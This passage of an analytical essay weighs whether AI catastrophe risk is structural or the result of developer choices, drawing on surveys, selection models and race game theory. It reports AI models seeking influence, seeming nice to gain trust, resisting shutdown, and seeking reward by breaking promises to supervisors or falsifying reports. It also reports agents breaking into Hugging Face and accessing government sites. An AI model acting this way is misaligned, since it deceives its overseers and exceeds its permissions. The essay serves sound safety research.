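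Whether Part I requires power-seeking affects how structural the scenario is. If it does, a developer who found a cheap way to prevent power-seeking could avert the scenario for everyone. If it doesn't, firms and governments would still use obedient AI to chase the same poor targets after that discovery.

### How likely researchers think each scenario is

In August 2020, a survey went out to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. They supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible. The scenarios were a sudden takeover by one hostile AI, Christiano's two parts, war and misuse. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.)

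Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Since they first worked in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover, possibly because they now thought something else would happen first.

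These figures are dated and are little help in separating decisions from structure. The survey defined war by its immediate cause, deliberate human action, so a war that almost any leader would have started counts the same as one started by an unusually reckless leader. Respondents also answered before Critch published the production web scenario and before Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual disempowerment. Some may have had similar ideas in mind when they chose "other", but most of the scenarios they described there had no public write-up.

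Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance systematically.

The closest newer opinion survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which specialists estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2020. On average, the specialists gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, concentration of power 18%, and competition between developers or states about 17%. When they assumed that governments and organisations took practical, affordable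 precautions, their estimate for competition fell to 7%, while concentration of power fell only to 11%.

These specialists evidently don't think competition is unstoppable. That is compatible with a structural account, because many organisations and governments would be taking precautions, not just one. But different, overlapping groups of specialists rated each risk, and their members may have imagined different precautions, so the gap between 7% and 11% doesn't mean much.

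Language models' answers are far more uniform. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The answer was loss of control over AI in 88% of cases, an AI race in 10%, organisational failure in 1%, and almost never malicious use. Kauk doesn't treat these as independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed what people have written, including earlier surveys. The models also had to pick a single cause, so for a scenario in which a race led a company to release a rogue AI, the answer could include the race or the loss of control, but not both.

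## Whether harmful AI goals come from mistakes or from selection

Suppose a company finds that its new model lies to users to finish its tasks. The company may have trained the model badly, in a way a more careful developer would have avoided. Or lying may help a model so much in training, and high-scoring models may sell so well, that almost any developer would have ended up with a model that lies. Bad training is the agential explanation, and selection by training and markets is the structural one. This is the first point on which the two accounts predict different things, because a different developer would probably have got a different result only if the agential explanation is right.

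### Patterns that seek influence

Christiano argues in Part II of *What failure looks like* that harmful AI goals can come from selection. Some things, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. Once one of them appears in a large system, its influence usually grows unless something competes with it or suppresses it. A commenter on the post points out that "influence" here means power and numbers, not just skill at persuading people.

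Training could produce AI systems that want influence even if nobody intends it to. A developer who trains a model in effect tries out an enormous number of ways of thinking and keeps the ones that perform well. A model that understands its situation and wants influence will perform well, because developers don't deploy models that perform badly, and an undeployed model has very little influence. The developer can't distinguish this model from one that simply wants to do the task by looking at the score alone.

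Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and the developer intended only one goal, so influence-seekers may be more common among the possible systems. But training changes a model gradually, and the model might learn roughly the right goal while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to raise its score. Even then, it would understand the goal imperfectly, and a little more influence-seeking might help its score as much as a little more understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

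Once influence-seeking behavior appears in AI systems, it could be very difficult to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. People can catch influence-seeking systems only while humans can still outthink them. After that, people need other AI systems to do the checking, and training may have made those systems seek influence too.

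At first, such systems would be useful, earning money for their owners or giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them into acting. Eventually people would depend on these systems so much that they couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might trigger such a failure. The catastrophe could also happen without bloodshed, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that their machines ignore it.

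This account is structural with respect to developers under the replacement test, because anyone who selects models by their scores runs the same risk. But as in Part I, a developer who found a cheap way to align AI might change the outcome for everyone.

Christiano adds that the argument doesn't depend on how the search takes place. It could happen inside one computer during training, or across an economy in which engineers and companies keep whatever works.

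### Natural selection among AI systems

The economy-wide version is the subject of a longer argument by Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet all of them:

- **Variation.** The members of a population differ. Companies will give their AI agents different goals and limits, and a less responsible company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".
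- **Inheritance**, which Hendrycks calls retention. New members resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of member leave more copies than others. Companies will buy more of the agents that make them money.

When all three conditions hold, selection follows. Hendrycks expects it to favor "selfish" agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people. An agent that will break the law when nobody is looking can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. Agents that resist shutdown, perhaps by making themselves essential to a power grid, will also tend to last longer.

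An agent with more options won't necessarily be copied more, though. A company that faces heavy fines may prefer an agent that never breaks the law. Hendrycks's example of a weak rule allows an agent to risk getting caught if the fines don't exceed the profits. The selection pressure therefore isn't fixed, since a government could weaken it by raising the fines.

### How fast selection works

We can use Lewontin's conditions to judge whether selection happens, but not how quickly. Suppose one type of AI system has 1% of the market and grows 2% a month faster than the rest. The ratio of its share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99, so it has to grow 99-fold for the type to reach half the market. That takes 232 months, or about 19 years. With an advantage of 20% a month, it takes 25 months, or about two years. Several governments could notice the problem and pass laws in 19 years, but two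 years may be too short for even one to do so.

The time also depends on how often developers replace their systems. Hendrycks emphasises that evolution proceeds by generations rather than by years, and that AI generations could be extremely short. If the advantage were 2% per generation instead of per month, the type would need 232 generations to reach half the market. With a new generation every day, that would take less than eight months.

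Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

*z* measures how much of some trait a system has, z̄ is its average over all systems, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next. The fitness *w* is the number of copies a system leaves divided by the average number, so a *w* of 1.1 means 10% more copies than average. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of (*w* − 1)(*z* − z̄). It is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. E means the average over all systems in the earlier period, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies. The covariance measures selection, while E(*w* Δ*z*) measures changes that occur during copying, for example because a developer retrains the next version.

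In the market example, let *z* be 1 for systems of the growing type and 0 for all others, so that z̄ is the type's market share. If the share is 1% and the advantage is 2%, the covariance is about 0.0002, and the share rises by only 0.02 percentage points in the first month. At a share of 50%, the same advantage adds about half a percentage point a month. Selection is slowest and easiest to stop at the beginning, when the type is rare and easy to overlook. If developers retrained 2% of the systems of this type each month to remove the trait, starting when its share was 1%, E(*w* Δ*z*) would be about −0.0002, and the type would stop spreading.

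The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't show that selection among AI systems is strong or that it favours harmful traits. To show either, we need to measure which traits help a system spread.

### Breeders and their foxes

The objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution also applies here. Developers have aims, so they resemble breeders more than nature, and dogs are mostly friendly because people bred friendly ones.

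Developers may also influence which motivations training can select from. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward can act only on the motivations a model tries out during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to examine how an AI's starting condition affects what later training strengthens, including "rich-get-richer" cases. A developer who gives a model good habits early might therefore leave later training with few bad ones to strengthen.

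The usual reply is that breeders often get traits they didn't choose. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tell this story in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* because they found something similar in language models. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

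Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different versions, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and each version was run three times. They then gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints to see whether changing the hint changed the answer.

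| How often the training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Nobody had rewarded the models for agreeing with people. But when most hints were right, answers that followed the hint were usually correct, so training that reinforced correct answers also reinforced following hints. Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to account for the change, and its estimates closely matched their measurements. Models trained without hints learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of the questions correctly when no hint was present.

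Selection explains how the habit spread, and the developer's error in choosing the hints explains why the habit helped. A developer who noticed the problem could use less reliable hints or, as Soubki and colleagues suggest, deduct points for the unwanted trait. Another developer with the same data would run about the same risk. Chance also mattered, since at three of the settings some runs went wrong and others didn't. The experiment used a very small model and an artificial task, so it shows how an unwanted trait can spread, but not how often this happens.

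Hendrycks replies differently, arguing that AI has many breeders because he expects many developers to compete. Even if some of them built unselfish systems, others would build less scrupulous ones that won more customers. As AI systems took over designing their successors, people would have less and less say in which systems spread. He contrasts this with a story he considers far too optimistic, in which a company called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market as Google has dominated search. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly every AI system in the world.

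That reply depends on what customers reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an assistant that can either send a document or withhold it. People keep the copies that did what the situation called for and discard the rest. All the copies face the same situation at once, so a family of assistants that always sends the document dies out the first time people want it withheld. Suppose, for illustration, that people want it sent 70% of the time and the assistant can't tell when. The family that grows fastest in the long run is then one whose copies send it 70% of the time. Selection in this model reproduces people's standards, so it favours good conduct only where people reward it. A customer who never checks how an agent got its results will reward bad conduct without knowing it.

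### Models that try to please their grader

If training favours a motive that developers don't want, a likely candidate is *reward-seeking*, which means doing what the model believes will score well, whether or not users or developers want it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

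Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They used checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

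| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could be much more or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

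Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided increasingly with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders or users. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though on three of the four main sets the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly toward the grader.

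These results fit the selection view well. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any training task, so any developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning might end up with a model that does it. Someone who blames avoidable mistakes can answer that OpenAI left safety training out of this run, so the experiment shows what one stage of training does, not what a careful company would release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would be enough. If a reward-seeking model has learned that the grader rewards honesty, it scores as well as an honest model, so the training has nothing to correct.

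Evidence from one company can't settle this, because that company may have made an unusual mistake. Højmark and colleagues report similar signs in Anthropic's models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of unspoken awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. In a forum comment, Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, says Claude checkpoints without safety training behave much like OpenAI's.

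Similar failures at two companies are only weak evidence of selection. Developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and use similar methods, so they could all be making the same mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the failure also appeared at developers with quite different methods.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result using versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. A single student project is limited evidence, and the method may work less well on a different model, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

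The size of the effect can also vary a lot between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some reward-seeking by fixing the tests that models can cheat on.

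### When training favours reward-seeking

One reason for the differences could be how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and each success strengthens a habit by 1%. A trick that works on only one kind of task succeeds 100 times and becomes about 2.7 times as strong. A habit of working out what the grader wants could succeed in all 1,000 rounds and would then become about 21,000 times as strong. If training had used only that one kind of task, the trick would have become just as strong as the habit.

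*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework. The framework breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the separate pressures that training applies, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

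If this is right, the pressure will be hard for any one developer to avoid, because customers want models that can do many different things, and developers produce them through varied training. But general helpfulness also works across many tasks, so it doesn't follow that varied training will favor reward-seeking over it. Apollo Research wants to measure such pressures so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of correcting its effects.

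Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally. It says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change which motives training favours. In *inoculation prompting*, for example, a developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable. A model motivated to follow instructions can then take the shortcut and score as well as a reward-seeker, so training no longer favours the reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues agree that this helps, but warn that the model may still learn unwanted lessons from the shortcuts.

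### Whether better methods remove the problem

If harmful goals come from avoidable mistakes, a developer should be able to remove them by changing its methods. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report such a case at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some older Claude models misbehaved when tested on fictional ethical dilemmas. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing dilemmas of their own, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training models on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

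The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on the test improved, but behaviour in separate audits didn't. A developer that checked only the test would have thought the problem was solved. Selection may work against developers here, because the obvious method also most directly rewards passing the test. Yet the same company found a better method, as we would expect if the original failure was avoidable.

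In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account of the company's wider experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. On the selection view, this happens because developers correct a model in a few situations while other training keeps rewarding the old behaviour everywhere else. But the cause may instead be that the methods are still immature, as Kutasov's comparison suggests. Researchers could test these explanations by applying the same alignment training to models that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. If selection is the cause, alignment training should generalise less well in models that have had more reinforcement learning.

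*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) further supports the view that failures are avoidable. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each trial took about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

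All ten failures already had public tests, so the agents had a score to improve. Christiano's influence-seekers would do well on such tests, because looking good is how they gain influence. Chen and colleagues therefore show that developers can cheaply fix many faults they know how to measure, but not that developers can fix a motive that affects behaviour only when nobody is testing for it.

As in Carlsmith's account, a fix that makes models less useful puts the developers who use it at a disadvantage. Suppose that only 1% of the models on the market lack such a fix at first. With an advantage of 2% a month, those models would take about 19 years to reach half the market, which would give governments time to make the fix compulsory. With an advantage of 20% a month, they would take only about two years.

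## Whether one developer's restraint would change the outcome

If a safety measure slows a developer down, its rivals may slow down too. In that case the outcome depends on companies' choices, and one company can change it by choosing differently. But the rivals may instead overtake it, in which case AI development is a trap that no company can escape by behaving well on its own.

### A model of the race

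Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe the trap mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins. When it is small, a team gains a lot by skimping on safety.
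- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

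Suppose two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. This can happen because a team may know what staff and money it has but not how hard AI is to build. Suppose also that both have chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time, and that one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

The team would then beat a rival that had been ahead by less than *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/2. Cutting safety pays until the gain and the cost are equal:

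*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

At that point neither team can do better by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If *μ* is at least 2*e*, neither team ever gains by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety. With *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, the teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and its expected value would be 0.5, but each would then be tempted to reduce its safety level.

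For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are some of the resulting chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
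|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does making skill more important. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, with enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (*μ*) at 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

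Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is limited to the size of its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Real developers know a lot about one another, since outsiders test and rank their models soon after release. But Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, because it can also prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

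### If one team in the model holds back

Armstrong and colleagues work out where the race settles but don't apply the one-actor test to it. With *e* and *μ* at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the model gives these results:

| Change | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| One team chooses complete safety and the others don't react | 44% | 80% |
| One team chooses complete safety and the others adjust | 12% | 75% |
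| Every team chooses complete safety | 0% | 0% |

In a race between two teams, one team's restraint has a large effect, mainly because it changes what the rival does. Once the rival knows that the other team won't cut corners, it expects to win most of the time and can raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. With five teams, the other four still have to beat one another, so the same restraint has only a small effect, much as one developer's withdrawal did little among twenty.

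In the two-team race, the careful team now wins only a third of the time, but its AI always works, so its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33. It could raise that to about 0.43 by secretly lowering its safety to 0.7 after the rival had relaxed. A sensible rival will therefore relax only if it has a reason to believe the careful team's promise.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a reckless team that finishes second might also cause one, which would make one leader's caution less useful. On the other hand, safety always slows a team down in the model, while real customers may prefer a safer system, such as one that doesn't delete their files. The model's teams also choose only once, agree about how dangerous AI is, and have no government above them, whereas a real company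 can watch its rivals for years, change its mind and lobby for a law.

### The case against racing

The model describes how teams would compete for a prize that is assumed to be worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries overestimate the prize. Their opponents believe that the first country to control AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and that a country such as the United States must therefore control it before China does.

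On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a value for one country and revise the values in two steps. They intend the numbers mainly to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
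| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several separate dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse, a preventive war and gradual loss of control. Solving alignment would remove only one of them. A race also makes alignment harder to solve. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result.

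The second revision reflects doubt that a small lead would be enough for domination. A rival a few months behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal the leader's model, since AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers.

After both revisions, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if its rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. The argument thus depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. With the final values, if the rival would race 90% of the time against a country that races, holding back is better only if it lowers that figure below 60%.

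Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint can change the outcome, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. In 2025 they argued that no true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many of their best models. If so, people who call a race inevitable may help to cause it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, though they note that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse has a reason to hold back even then.

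### Staying ahead in order to be careful

The usual reply is that some developers are more careful than others, so a careful one should stay in front. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won, a careless one would have a 40% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is 25%, and it rises to 40% if the careful developer drops out.

But the careful developer's presence may also speed up the race. If the competition raises its own chance of causing a disaster to 30% and its rival's to 50%, the overall chance is 40% again, the same as if it had stayed out. Any developer can also make the same reply. If two rival companies each sincerely believe they are the careful one, both have a reason to keep going, and replacing the head of either with another sincere believer would not change that.

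Anthropic used a version of this reply when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

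In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added other reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be beyond any single company; the research organisation RAND had judged the security needed to keep out the most capable states "currently not possible". One executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

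Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, but only while it still has a significant lead. The leader in the race model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, slowing down for safety only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety standards and it needs time to match them.

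The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. The race model supports part of this criticism. In that model, one team's restraint greatly lowered the risk between two teams because the rival could rely on it. A rival can't rely much on a promise that a developer withdraws before it requires a sacrifice.

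The earlier policy does seem to have influenced others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas later helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. That is evidence against the view that one company's choices make no difference. However, Anthropic also says that the safeguards it had introduced by then came at a reasonable cost, so we can't infer that rivals would also have copied a long pause.

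### Matching a careless rival

OpenAI's safety framework also makes its precautions depend on what other developers do. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The wording may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

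If five companies each agree to relax their standards when any other does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit how far its standards can fall, since they require it to stay more protective than its rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. Such a clause can be reasonable for the company and still give a reckless competitor more influence.

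The two companies' actions later in 2026 fit the trap less well than their policies do. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August, after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models, which OpenAI said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

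These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that one could stop for a year. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to act. One of its agents had exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and caused a leak of users' images, and other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. Another company might well have paused too after the same incidents.

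OpenAI's leaders evidently don't want to rely on a pause by OpenAI alone. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. By October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had described how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and common safety standards to keep cautious companies from losing ground. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for legislation to slow the most advanced work. Both companies are asking for a change in the conditions of the race. One would expect this if they believe the structural account, but a company might also ask for common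 rules because they suit its business.

### When a customer can go elsewhere

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a rare real-world instance of the replacement test, because the Pentagon wanted much the same service from any company that would supply it. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

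Within hours of the Pentagon's announcement in late February 2026, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. One supplier's refusal therefore did not keep advanced AI out of those networks, which is what we would expect if the structural account is right.

It is less clear that the replacement led to the same outcome. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published allowed all lawful uses, so the protection depended heavily on existing law. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance. Anthropic's stand may have made those terms stricter than they would otherwise have been, but we can't tell without knowing how the military uses the models, which is largely secret.

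The government changed suppliers and also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A customer who can easily go elsewhere has little need to punish a company that refuses, so the designation suggests that officials thought Anthropic's refusal mattered, perhaps as an example to others. The punishment makes future refusals riskier. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. If it wins, refusing will become safer for other suppliers too, but they will still be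 able to take the work Anthropic refuses.

### Keeping a discovery secret

Some kinds of restraint may be easier to maintain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

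By the replacement test, the discovery itself looks structural. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that two companies made it separately and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. If Anthropic had never tested its models on cryptography, somebody else would have found weaknesses at about the same time. The companies make the same point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

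Publication is different because a single company can affect the outcome far more by revealing a method than by keeping it secret, since others who know the method may still let it out. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies know how an attack works and each has an independent 10% chance of letting it out within a year. The chance that it gets out is 27%. If one company made its secrets perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 19%, but if one decided to publish, it would rise to 100%.

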